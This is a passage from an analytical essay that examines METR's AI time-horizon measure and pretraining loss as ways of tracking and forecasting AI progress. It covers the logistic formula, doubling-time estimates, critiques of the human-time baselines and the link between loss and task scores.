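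Suppose that a system has a horizon of 60 minutes, and that β is 0.6 when the logarithms are to base 2, so that each doubling of task length lowers the number inside σ by 0.6. The formula then gives these success rates:

| Human time of the task | Doublings from the horizon | Number inside σ | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | −3 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 15 minutes | −2 | 1.2 | 77% |
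| 30 minutes | −1 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 60 minutes | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 4 hours | 2 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 8 hours | 3 | −1.8 | 14% |

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. This system would complete about six in seven tasks that take people seven and a half minutes, and about one in seven that take a working day.

At the 80% horizon, p is 0.8, so the number inside σ must be ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or 1.386. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the 80% horizon is 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 doublings below the 50% horizon. Since 2^2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is 60/5, or about 12 minutes. This fivefold gap agrees with the four- to sixfold gap in the paper, which corresponds to slopes between 0.69 and 0.54. In the first version of the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes.

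At 99%, the same calculation gives about 18 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons. It explains on its page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, and that a few faulty tasks could change the result. When a system fails only one task in a hundred, one broken scoring program makes a large difference.

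The ratio between the two horizons depends only on β, which can differ between systems. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. For Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. The 50% horizon more than doubled, but the 80% horizon hardly changed. The ratio between them therefore rose from about 5 to almost 11, which by the formula means that β fell from 0.57 to 0.41. Someone who needs reliable work would have seen much less progress between these two models than someone who can accept a 50% success rate, although both models' estimates are uncertain.

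The formula adapts item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. Kwa and colleagues instead set a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of the time it takes humans, and estimate only the AI system's ability and slope from its answers. The result is therefore in minutes instead of abstract points, and METR can add a new model without changing the horizons of the others. However, this approach assumes that tasks that take humans the same time are about equally hard for an AI, apart from chance.

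That assumption holds fairly well on average. When Kwa and colleagues averaged success rates across all the models, the logarithm of human time accounted for 83% of the variation between tasks. But the formula makes no allowance for guessing, and some of the SWAA questions are multiple choice, with a random answer right a quarter of the time. Kwa and colleagues say this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and does not meaningfully change their results.

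### Human time is not running time

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans about two hours, not to how long an AI can work on its own. Confusing the two is the most common misreading of METR's chart, and the wording makes it easy to do. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement of the paper, describes the measure as "the length of tasks AI agents can complete", but does not specify in that sentence whose time is counted. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports MIT Technology Review's view that people often misinterpreted the original plot because its measures are complex.

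The hours in a time horizon are the time people need for a task, used as a measure of its difficulty. According to METR, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps, often writing a program in one go and having less to look up. If a system finishes a two-hour task in 20 minutes, METR still counts it as a two-hour task. Similarly, running for two days without stopping does not show that a system has a two-day horizon.

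A developer also cannot lengthen the horizon by stringing short tasks together. METR regards a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work. METR uses "long task" to mean one whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a complicated system in which every repair reveals another fault.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that the system completes every time, tasks that it never completes, and tasks that it completes only sometimes. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 were run again, it would therefore complete some of the tasks it had failed, but it would fail many of them again.

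### From horizons to a doubling time

The second fit uses one horizon for each frontier model, meaning the best model available at the time. METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against the date on which the developer announced the model, and draws the straight line that minimises the squared vertical distances:

log₂ h = a + b × (release date in days)

The doubling time is 1/b, the number of days in which log₂ h rises by one. Kwa and colleagues estimated it at 212 days in the original version of their paper, without o3, and at 207 days in the version they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, which included o3. METR got 196 days when it re-estimated the trend with a larger task suite in January 2026.

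The first and last models alone would give a similar doubling time. From GPT-2 in February 2019 to o3 in April 2025, the horizon doubled 11.7 times in 2,253 days, or once every 193 days. The regression gives a longer doubling time because it also uses the models in between.

OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested later versions, which OpenAI describes as equally good, and plotted them at the original models' release dates.

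The trend in the 80% horizon has a doubling time of 204 days, almost the same as at 50%. The logistic formula implies this if the slope β stays roughly constant from model to model, because the 80% horizon is then a roughly constant fraction of the 50% horizon. The agreement between the two doubling times is weaker confirmation than two independent measurements would be, because both horizons come from one curve fitted to one set of results. If slopes keep falling, as they did between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the two doubling times will differ more.

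### How uncertain the slope is

The 95% interval for the doubling time is 166 to 240 days, which corresponds to the time horizon growing by a factor of 2.9 to 4.6 per year. METR calculated the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap of 10,000 samples. For each sample, it drew task families, then tasks within each family, then runs within each task, all at random with replacement. It then repeated the whole fit on that sample and recorded the doubling time. The interval covers the middle 95% of these doubling times.

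The bootstrap resamples at three levels because the results are not independent. Eight runs of one model on one task provide much less information than single runs on eight different tasks, and tasks in the same family resemble each other. Resampling only individual runs would treat each run as independent evidence and make the interval too narrow.

METR's interval for the doubling time reflects only how much the estimate would change if METR had used other tasks of the same kind. METR did not resample the models or the timed human attempts, so the interval leaves out variation in those attempts and the chance that developers might have released a somewhat different dozen models.

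METR trusts the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon, which can be very uncertain. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours and quotes Rein's warning that the measurement is "extremely noisy". The model completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were hard enough to show the limit of its ability.

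Much of this error is common to all the models. Some tasks are easier for AI than their human time suggests, and they tend to be easier for every model. If METR included too many of them, it would overestimate every horizon. If every horizon were overestimated by a factor of two, each point on the logarithmic chart would be one doubling too high, but the line would have the same slope. An error in a single point also has a limited effect on the line. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 were 5 hours instead of 12, its point would drop by 1.3 doublings on a chart that spans more than fourteen.

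This argument fails for errors that grow or shrink with task length, because they shift the horizons of old and new models by different amounts and so change the slope of the trend line. Loss laws have the same weakness, as Schaeffer and colleagues' altered parameter counts showed. Kwa and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, another set of programming tasks. The available time estimates were much too low for the easiest tasks, which shortened the weaker models' horizons and produced a doubling time of about 70 days. The bootstrap would not have revealed this mistake, because resampling the same tasks repeats the same wrong times.

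### Why an exponential

METR found the exponential trend rather than assuming it, as Nguyen and Fithian pointed out, because release dates enter only in the second fit. The logarithms in the first fit do not force the trend to be exponential either. If the best models' actual horizons had grown by 20 minutes a year, their estimated horizons would have grown by about the same amount, and the curve on METR's logarithmic chart would have flattened out.

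Rein had not expected such a regular trend. He told AXRP that he had been very sceptical of plotting progress against calendar time, because progress seemed to depend on arbitrary company decisions, such as who gets how many chips. He now thinks the trend is closer to an economic model of competing firms than to an ordinary benchmark result.

Kwa and colleagues compared the exponential with two other simple curves, a straight line on ordinary axes and a hyperbola. The straight line fitted poorly. A line from GPT-2's 2 seconds to o3's 110 minutes would put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at just over 70 minutes, but Lee gives its horizon as 4 minutes. An exponential through the same two points would put it at 7 minutes. The hyperbola, which bends upwards faster than an exponential and reaches infinity on a definite date, also fitted poorly. The exponential had an R² of at least 0.96 with only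 two constants to adjust.

Those results rule out steady linear growth, but they are much weaker evidence against curves that resemble an exponential over the period of the data. A logistic curve grows exponentially at first and then levels off. METR did not use one because it had seen no sign of levelling off, and without one, small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. A double exponential, in which the growth rate itself increases, includes the plain exponential as a special case, so it can always fit at least as well. Kwa and colleagues rejected it because, with only 12 models, the extra constants would probably have fitted the noise. That is a sensible reason to choose the simpler curve, but it does not show that growth is not speeding up. Kwa and colleagues expect that growth would have to speed up at some point if anyone builds an AI that can do everything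 human experts can, because that AI would complete tasks of any length and so have an infinite horizon.

The doubling time is also less certain than the 207-day estimate suggests, because it depends on which tasks and models go into the fit. Leaving out the SWAA tasks and fitting only models from 2023 onwards gave 172 days, which Kwa and colleagues consider within the margin of error. Fitting only the 2024 models gave about three months. By September 2025, Rein thought that the faster pace of the 2024 models had predicted new releases better than the seven-month trend. But he had very low confidence in this, and called it "pretty sketchy" to fit separate lines to 10 or 15 points.

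## What loss and human working time measure

Extending either curve assumes that its vertical axis measures the same thing at high values as at low ones. This holds for loss in one exact sense, but for time horizons it depends on whether the time people need for a task is a good measure of its difficulty for an AI, which researchers can check.

### What a nat is worth

A fall of 0.1 nats in loss means the same thing anywhere on the scale, because it always multiplies the model's typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean over the text) by e^0.1, an increase of 10.5%. Going from a loss of 3.0 to 2.9 raises that probability from 5.0% to 5.5%, and going from 2.0 to 1.9 raises it from 13.5% to 15.0%. Zero also has a definite meaning, since a model with zero loss would predict every token correctly and with certainty.

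Losses are comparable only on the same text and the same tokens, but differences in tokens are easy to correct for. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage of 1,000 characters, for a total surprise of 500 nats. If one model splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses are 2.0 and 2.5 nats per token. Dividing by characters instead gives both models 0.5 nats per character. No such correction exists for different texts, because some texts are easier to predict. The fitted irreducible losses of 1.69 on DeepMind's collection of text and 1.87 on C4 therefore don't show which team had the better models.

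A claim that a developer has removed half of the avoidable error is much less certain than the loss figure behind it, because the claim also depends on an estimate of the loss floor. Chinchilla's excess loss over that floor was 0.25 with the published constants but 0.16 with the 2024 refit.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. In a March 2026 review of its modelling choices, METR (2026) considered letting a task's difficulty for AI systems differ from what human time predicts, and thought this relatively unlikely to move results outside its confidence intervals. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tried this change on METR's public results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in 79 families.

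Their first model keeps the logistic curve but makes the measure of difficulty flexible:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

The log-odds are the number inside σ in METR's formula, and t is again the task's human time. Each AI system has its own ability, α, while all the systems share the slope β and the function f. If f were a straight line, this would be METR's formula with a common slope, which Nguyen and Fithian used as their baseline because it predicts better than separate slopes. They made f a spline, a smooth curve built from cubic pieces, which can rise steeply in some places and hardly at all in others but can't fall. METR had already tried a separate spline for each AI system, and these did not beat the baseline. A shared spline has far fewer constants than separate ones, and the results of all 26 systems help determine its shape.

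The second model uses item-response theory to give each task a difficulty of its own:

difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

Two tasks that both take people 20 minutes can now differ in difficulty, and the model estimates the difference from which systems completed each one. It also accounts for the tendency of an AI's repeated runs at one task to end the same way. All the runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas the baseline formula predicts about 60%.

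A more flexible curve always fits existing data at least as well as a simpler version, so Nguyen and Fithian tested both models on tasks left out of the fit. They divided the 79 families into five groups, fitted each model to four of the groups, predicted the results in the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been left out once. Splitting a family between groups would have given a model fitted to one crossword task an unfair advantage in predicting another. They scored the predictions in four ways, each with three different task weightings. Both models had better average scores than the baseline on all 12 measures.

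Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4, and for most individual systems the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest systems, the three fitted curves are nearly the same. The refit therefore changes the horizon estimates for 2023 and 2024 more than those for 2026. Some of the revised horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals, contrary to what METR had expected in March.

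The estimated f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that stretch were about equally hard for AI systems on average, although some took people up to 15 times longer than others. To illustrate the effect on a horizon with invented values, suppose that each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, except between 3 and 30 minutes, where it lowers them by only 0.1. The resulting success rates can be compared with those from a straight line.

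| 50% horizon | Success on one-hour tasks, straight line | Success on one-hour tasks, with a flat stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 7% | 28% |
| 30 minutes | 35% | 35% |
| 5 hours | 80% | 80% |

With the flat stretch, raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes adds 7 percentage points to the success rate on one-hour tasks, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours adds 45. METR's chart would show these two tenfold rises as equal increases. The first requires only a little more ability, because a system that can do half of the 3-minute tasks can already do nearly half of the 30-minute ones.

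Nguyen and Fithian compared their ability scores, α, with METR's published horizons. Once rescaled with two constants, the scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own model did. A system's estimated ability depends on its results on every task, and the flat stretch is short enough that a straight line still gives nearly the right ability. The error comes from using the straight line to convert that ability back into minutes. METR's published figures may therefore be better read as scores for software ability than as lengths of tasks.

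This is mildly reassuring about the growth trend, since it suggests that ability on METR's tasks has risen steadily, but it is a problem for forecasting when a system will reach a month-long horizon. Such a forecast depends on the conversion from ability to human time continuing in a straight line beyond about 30 hours, where METR's tasks end, and Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason why it should. The flat stretch they found covers 3.9 doublings. If another as wide lay between a day and a month of work, AI systems could cross it with hardly any gain in ability, instead of taking the roughly two years that a 207-day doubling time implies. A steep stretch would delay them.

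### Five questions for both measures

Nguyen and Fithian propose a checklist for judging whether a scale like METR's measures what people take it to measure. They use the term "annotation" for whatever gives the scale its units, which for METR is human working time.

1. Do the tasks represent the real tasks that the measure is meant to be about?
2. Are one number for each AI's ability and one for each task's difficulty enough to describe the results?
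3. Does the annotation have an objective meaning that is the same for every task, and did someone measure it well?
4. Does the annotation predict which tasks an AI will complete?
5. Does a given difference in the annotation correspond to the same difference in difficulty all along the scale?

Nguyen and Fithian assume that the answers to the first three questions are yes and test only the last two. Human time predicts success well across the whole suite, but it predicts little between 2 and 30 minutes, so equal multiples of human time do not mean equal gains in that range. Their data also raise some doubt about the second question. Repeated runs of one AI on one task agree more often than the AI's ability and the task's difficulty can explain, so individual systems must have their own strengths and gaps.

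Loss does much better on the third question because it needs no annotation. The next token in the text is the correct answer, and its probability means the same thing throughout. Loss does worse on the first question because predicting text is rarely the work a forecaster cares about. A single average also doesn't show whether the improvement came from code, prose or tables of numbers, but a developer can easily compute a separate loss for each. The last two questions arise only when someone uses loss to predict success at tasks, and they are then at least as hard to answer as they are for human time.

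### Whose working time

Most critics of METR's chart object to the human times, since a task's length depends on who does it. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in its own code as the maintainers, who already knew the code. If maintainers' times applied to the whole suite, the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 would shrink to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours, though this overstates the problem because most of METR's tasks are self-contained and need little knowledge of an existing codebase. A horizon is still relative to a particular kind of worker, in this case a skilled newcomer.

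In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to the sample of people who set the HCAST times, who were recruited mainly through the professional networks of METR's staff. He estimates that there were about three successful attempts per task (286 across 97 tasks), many of them by the same people. Witkin calls it unscientific to generalise from so few people, recruited from the same circle, to all software engineers, let alone to humans in general.

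He also objects that METR paid them by the hour, so slow workers earned more. But METR also paid bonuses, so working slowly wasn't always the best choice. Anyone who completed a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on it, and the fastest person also received the full rate multiplied by that average. Someone paid $75 an hour for a task with an average time of two hours would earn $300 by finishing first after one hour or last after three, but only $150 by finishing in one hour if someone else was faster. A contractor with other work waiting would do best to hurry, but one with no other work and little chance of being fastest would earn more by working slowly.

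Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original paper, covered much of the same ground in a METR note published in January 2026, the same month as Witkin's essay, which the note doesn't mention. Kwa agrees that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster. He estimates that different conventions for human times could shift horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. Using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would alone raise the average times by about 25%. He thinks applying one convention consistently mattered most, because the aim was to estimate the slope of the trend, not the exact horizon of any one model.

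Kwa's argument about the slope is stronger than Witkin's, because contractors who were all equally slow would not change the doubling time. But Witkin's criticism is a reason not to read a two-hour horizon as two hours of an average engineer's work.

Errors that grow with task length do change the doubling time, but Kwa points out that the effect over the whole record would be modest because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. If METR had overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the true range would be 12.3 doublings, and a doubling time of 207 days would become 224. The effect on a short recent period could be much larger. Only 3.6 doublings separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, from Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, and removing one would lengthen the doubling time over that period by nearly 40%. Kwa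 credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with the concern that errors in the longest tasks could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

METR knows least about the human times for its longest tasks. For 29% of the 228 tasks, the human time is an expert's estimate. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that, for a task the contributor wrote, METR's data listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

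Leaving out failed attempts adds another error, which the same contributor illustrates with two hypothetical tasks. One takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and the other anywhere from 1 to 100, with all times in each range equally likely. If everyone gives up after 10 hours, the successful attempts at both tasks have the same average time. Only the failure rate, about nine in ten for the second task, shows that the second task takes longer, and METR's averages ignore failures.

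In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data, treating each human time as an uncertain estimate and carrying that uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time. Taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%, in the direction Kwa had predicted. Uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

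A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the 207-day rate. That error is large for an estimate of what an AI can do today but tolerable for a forecast about 2030. ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias that the analysis could not test, and has asked METR for the data needed to test it. If METR assigned its stronger people to its harder tasks, the measured times for those tasks are too short, by an amount that grows with difficulty, and the doubling time is also wrong.

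People's failures can also serve as a yardstick in their own right. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits a success curve to the human attempts and looks for the longest tasks on which an AI is still more reliable than people. This crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Much of that difference could come from the definition. If both curves are logistic with constant slopes, each doubling of the AI's 50% horizon multiplies the crossing point by

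2^(β_AI / (β_AI − β_human))

Human success rates fall more slowly with task length than AI success rates do. If the human slope were 72% of the AI slope, the exponent would be 3.6, which would shorten a doubling time of 6.8 months to 1.9 months. As the two slopes approach each other, the task length at which the success rates cross grows without limit. METR gives its human success rates little weight because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. If people gave up out of boredom, the crossing point would appear to be at a longer task length than it really is.

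### Work outside METR's tasks

In July 2025, Kwa and Vincent Cheng applied METR's method to nine benchmarks, several of them outside software. According to Kwa's METR note, the horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer from its screen image were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models processed images poorly. That gap is between five and seven doublings, so if computer-use horizons grew at the same rate as software horizons, they would be three to four years behind.

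For questions about videos, the length of the video barely predicted whether a model would answer correctly, so Kwa and Cheng concluded that a time horizon was not a sound measure there. A person has to watch an hour-long film to answer a question that may depend on a single scene. That hour reflects how much there is to watch, not how hard the question is.

Nguyen and Fithian cite a broader result from Mertens and colleagues, who collected thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output on tasks from the labour market in 2026. Human time was a weak predictor of success across a wide range of economically relevant tasks. When success hardly depends on length, one can still fit a curve and read off a horizon, but the horizon becomes extremely sensitive to small changes in success rate, so a chart of horizons could show very fast growth while the AI systems improved very little. For example,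 if a system's success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 55% and each doubling of length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, the horizon goes from 60 to about 76 minutes. If each doubling lowers them by only 0.1, the same improvement raises the horizon to four hours.

Even within software, measures of human effort can fail to predict models' success. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and how often models completed it. Price should be a fair proxy for an engineer's hours, and Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why it doesn't predict their success.

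Time horizons on some other task suites grow about as fast as METR's. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates horizons on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months since 2023. METR's values of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 also imply a doubling every four to five months, although the horizon lengths themselves agree much less well across the two suites.

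| Model | Horizon on WeirdML | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.7 hours | about 12 hours |

The WeirdML figures are three to six times longer than METR's for models that METR had also tested on machine-learning problems. As in the reanalysis of human times, the level is uncertain but the rate of growth is steadier.

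Witkin does not accept agreement between benchmarks as confirmation. In a comment under his article in Transformer, he argues that annotators often guessed the human times on the other benchmarks, that the tasks there are no more realistic than METR's, and that AI companies train their models hard on all of them. Errors shared by every benchmark would not cancel out, and he is right that the nine benchmarks are not independent measurements. However, the method gave a poor fit on video and very short horizons on computer use. Shared errors don't easily explain those results, which show that the method does not always reproduce METR's result.

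### Whether any scale has equal steps

Gregory Lewis, one of the critics whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, went further in August 2026 and argued that no available measure of AI ability has equal steps. On a thermometer, which does have equal steps, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. But someone who scores six out of ten on a mathematics exam is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores four, and we still can't conclude that they are 50% better. Correlation with ability is enough to rank two systems, but showing how much better one is, or whether progress is speeding up, requires a nearly exact relationship with ability, which Lewis thinks no existing measure has.

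He gives a strong example from METR's chart. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes. If each extra minute of horizon represented the same gain in ability, the step between these two versions would have been larger than all previous progress in AI, which hardly anyone believes. Taking the logarithm of the horizon avoids this conclusion, but it also turns the exponential into a straight line.

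Lewis offers an explanation for why horizons grow exponentially. In studies of human test-takers, completion times tend to spread out on a logarithmic scale, as though each step up in difficulty multiplied the time by a constant. If so, an AI that improved by equal steps would see its horizon multiply at each step, and the exponential would come from the way people slow down on hard problems. He finds that a model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of METR's tasks it completes. Nguyen and Fithian's result fits this account, since the ability scores that match METR's chart rise in a roughly straight line over time. But their scores measure ability in log-odds of success on METR's tasks, and the choice of log-odds is a convention too. Whether AI is really improving exponentially may have no answer until someone specifies what the answer will be used for. Lewis regards economic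 figures as the least bad summary, because they measure something people care about directly.

Equal drops in loss multiply the geometric mean probability a model gives the next token by the same factor, as the arithmetic of nats showed, but they may not be equal gains in ability. Early in training, a model lowers its loss by learning which words are common and how to spell them. Near the floor, it can only remove the last few hundredths of a nat by learning rarer and subtler regularities in the text, which may matter more to someone who wants it to do research. If three models have losses of 2.4, 2.1 and 1.9 on the same text, the second improvement may be the larger gain in ability even though it is smaller in nats.

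| Scale | From the first model to the second | From the second model to the third |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Falls by 0.3 | Falls by 0.2 |
| Perplexity | Falls by 2.9 | Falls by 1.5 |
| Excess loss, if the floor is 1.8 | Falls by half | Falls by two thirds |

Progress slowed on the first two scales and sped up on the third. Lewis's objection therefore applies to loss as well, as he says. He compares loss to human reaction time, which has good units and is related to intelligence, although a person who reacts twice as fast is not twice as intelligent.

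Unequal steps on a scale undermine claims about the speed of progress more than forecasts of when a system will pass a threshold. Changing the scale preserves the order of values, so a model reaches a loss of 1.86 or a horizon of one month on the same day whichever scale is used. But the scale determines which curve looks straight, and forecasters usually extend the straight one. For loss, a power law has at least fitted far better than an exponential. For horizons, the straight line is based on a few dozen models at most, and extending it past 30 hours also depends on how human time relates to AI difficulty for tasks not yet in METR's data.

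## Whether better scores mean more real ability

Forecasters usually want to know what work an AI will be able to do, which neither loss nor time horizons measure directly. If they use loss, they have to infer how well a model will do tasks from how well it predicts text. Time horizons are already based on completing tasks, so the remaining inference is smaller, from METR's tasks to the ones people do at work.

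### From loss to task scores

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on particular tasks often do not rise smoothly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected cases in which scores stayed close to zero for small models and then jumped for larger ones. On a set of arithmetic problems, for instance, versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right until they reached about 13 billion parameters. If abilities appear this suddenly, even an exactly correct loss law may not predict them.

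Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and gets credit only if all ten are right. If the model's loss on the answer is L nats per token, its chance of writing the whole answer correctly is e^(−10L).

| Loss per token of the answer | Typical probability of each right token | Chance of the whole answer |
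|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 8% |
| 0.125 | 88% | 29% |
| 0.0625 | 94% | 54% |

The loss halves with each row. The middle column rises steadily, while the last column stays near zero for the first two rows and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement became gradual. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

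This explains the jumps, but they still matter, because someone who needs a correct sum has no use for one with nine correct digits out of ten. More usefully, the reply suggests a way to forecast, which is to predict the smooth quantity and then convert it into a score. The conversion requires the loss on the answers, but a developer's headline figure is an average over all kinds of text. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the loss on those tokens drops from 2 to 0.1 nats, the model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.00002 nats.

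Multiple-choice tests are harder still to predict, because the score also depends on the wrong options. A model can give the right option a higher probability than before and still choose a wrong one whose probability has risen more. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified this as a major obstacle in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

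Some predictions have nevertheless worked well. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's loss on each task's answers from its size and training text, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy. They fitted both steps to small models that took 1% of the compute of the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. They predicted both target models' accuracy to within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tests, but their average error on four others was 6.9 points.

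In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked at published results on 46 tasks that had not been chosen for their predictability. On only 18 of them (39%) did scores improve smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores were too noisy to show a trend, stayed flat, jumped, or got worse. Seemingly harmless changes to the setup, such as measuring loss on a different text, could also change the pattern.

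The 39% is probably too pessimistic for a developer of large models, since the models behind it had at most about 7 billion parameters and some of the tasks may have been too hard for all of them. But a forecaster looking at small models has the same problem, because a flat line could mean either that a task will stay out of reach or that scores are about to jump, as they do in the table.

### What training after pretraining does to the link

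All of these studies tested models straight after pretraining. Developers then train them further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Loss on ordinary text does not capture what this further training adds.

A forecast based on pretraining loss alone would have missed almost all of the growth in time horizon between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The time horizon rose from 4 minutes to around 6 hours, or six and a half doublings, while OpenAI's published losses for the two models differ little. The trend that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted, 0.022 nats a year, amounts to about 0.06 nats over the period, which raises the typical probability of the right token by 6%. The blogger thezvi notes the small difference in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity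 As Measure of Intelligence* and credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models.

The loss figures have weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the chart's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text. Still, loss and horizon would be closely linked over those years only if the error were very large and happened to cancel out a real improvement.

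Pretraining started improving quickly again in 2026, and Pachocki thinks the effect on ability was dramatic. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and he writes that groundbreaking results began when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76 on its test text. He expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know which ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that no one had predicted the loss at which the mathematical results would arrive. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account but doubts that it shows the lower loss caused the breakthroughs, since so much else was improving at the same time. A threshold identified afterwards, for one ability, is not yet enough to forecast when others will appear.

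### Tidy tasks and messy ones

METR measures time horizons on finished models, so unlike loss, they include the effects of later training. This creates another problem, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as it can for METR's tasks. In a METR note of January 2026, Kwa points out that any task a program can grade can also be used for training. He says it would be hard for METR to write gradable tasks that don't overstate real ability, because they would have to be more realistic than the ones AI companies use for training. METR gave a similar warning about its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The index behind that figure covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

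METR has been open about how its tasks differ from ordinary work. Witkin quotes the original paper's list of differences: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. Lee adds that real workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, that their goals can change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

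Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters by scoring their longer tasks for "messiness". They gave each task one point for every feature it had from a list of 16, including a new situation, surroundings that change while the AI is working, the possibility of an irreversible mistake, and success criteria the AI has to find out for itself. Among tasks of similar length, success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point. But when they split the tasks into a tidier and a messier group, AI systems had improved at a similar pace on both.

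That result is the best argument for trusting the growth rate more than the horizons themselves, but it covers a narrow range of tasks. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The trend is similar for tidy tasks and slightly messier ones, but extending it to research is a further extrapolation.

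### Code that passes its tests

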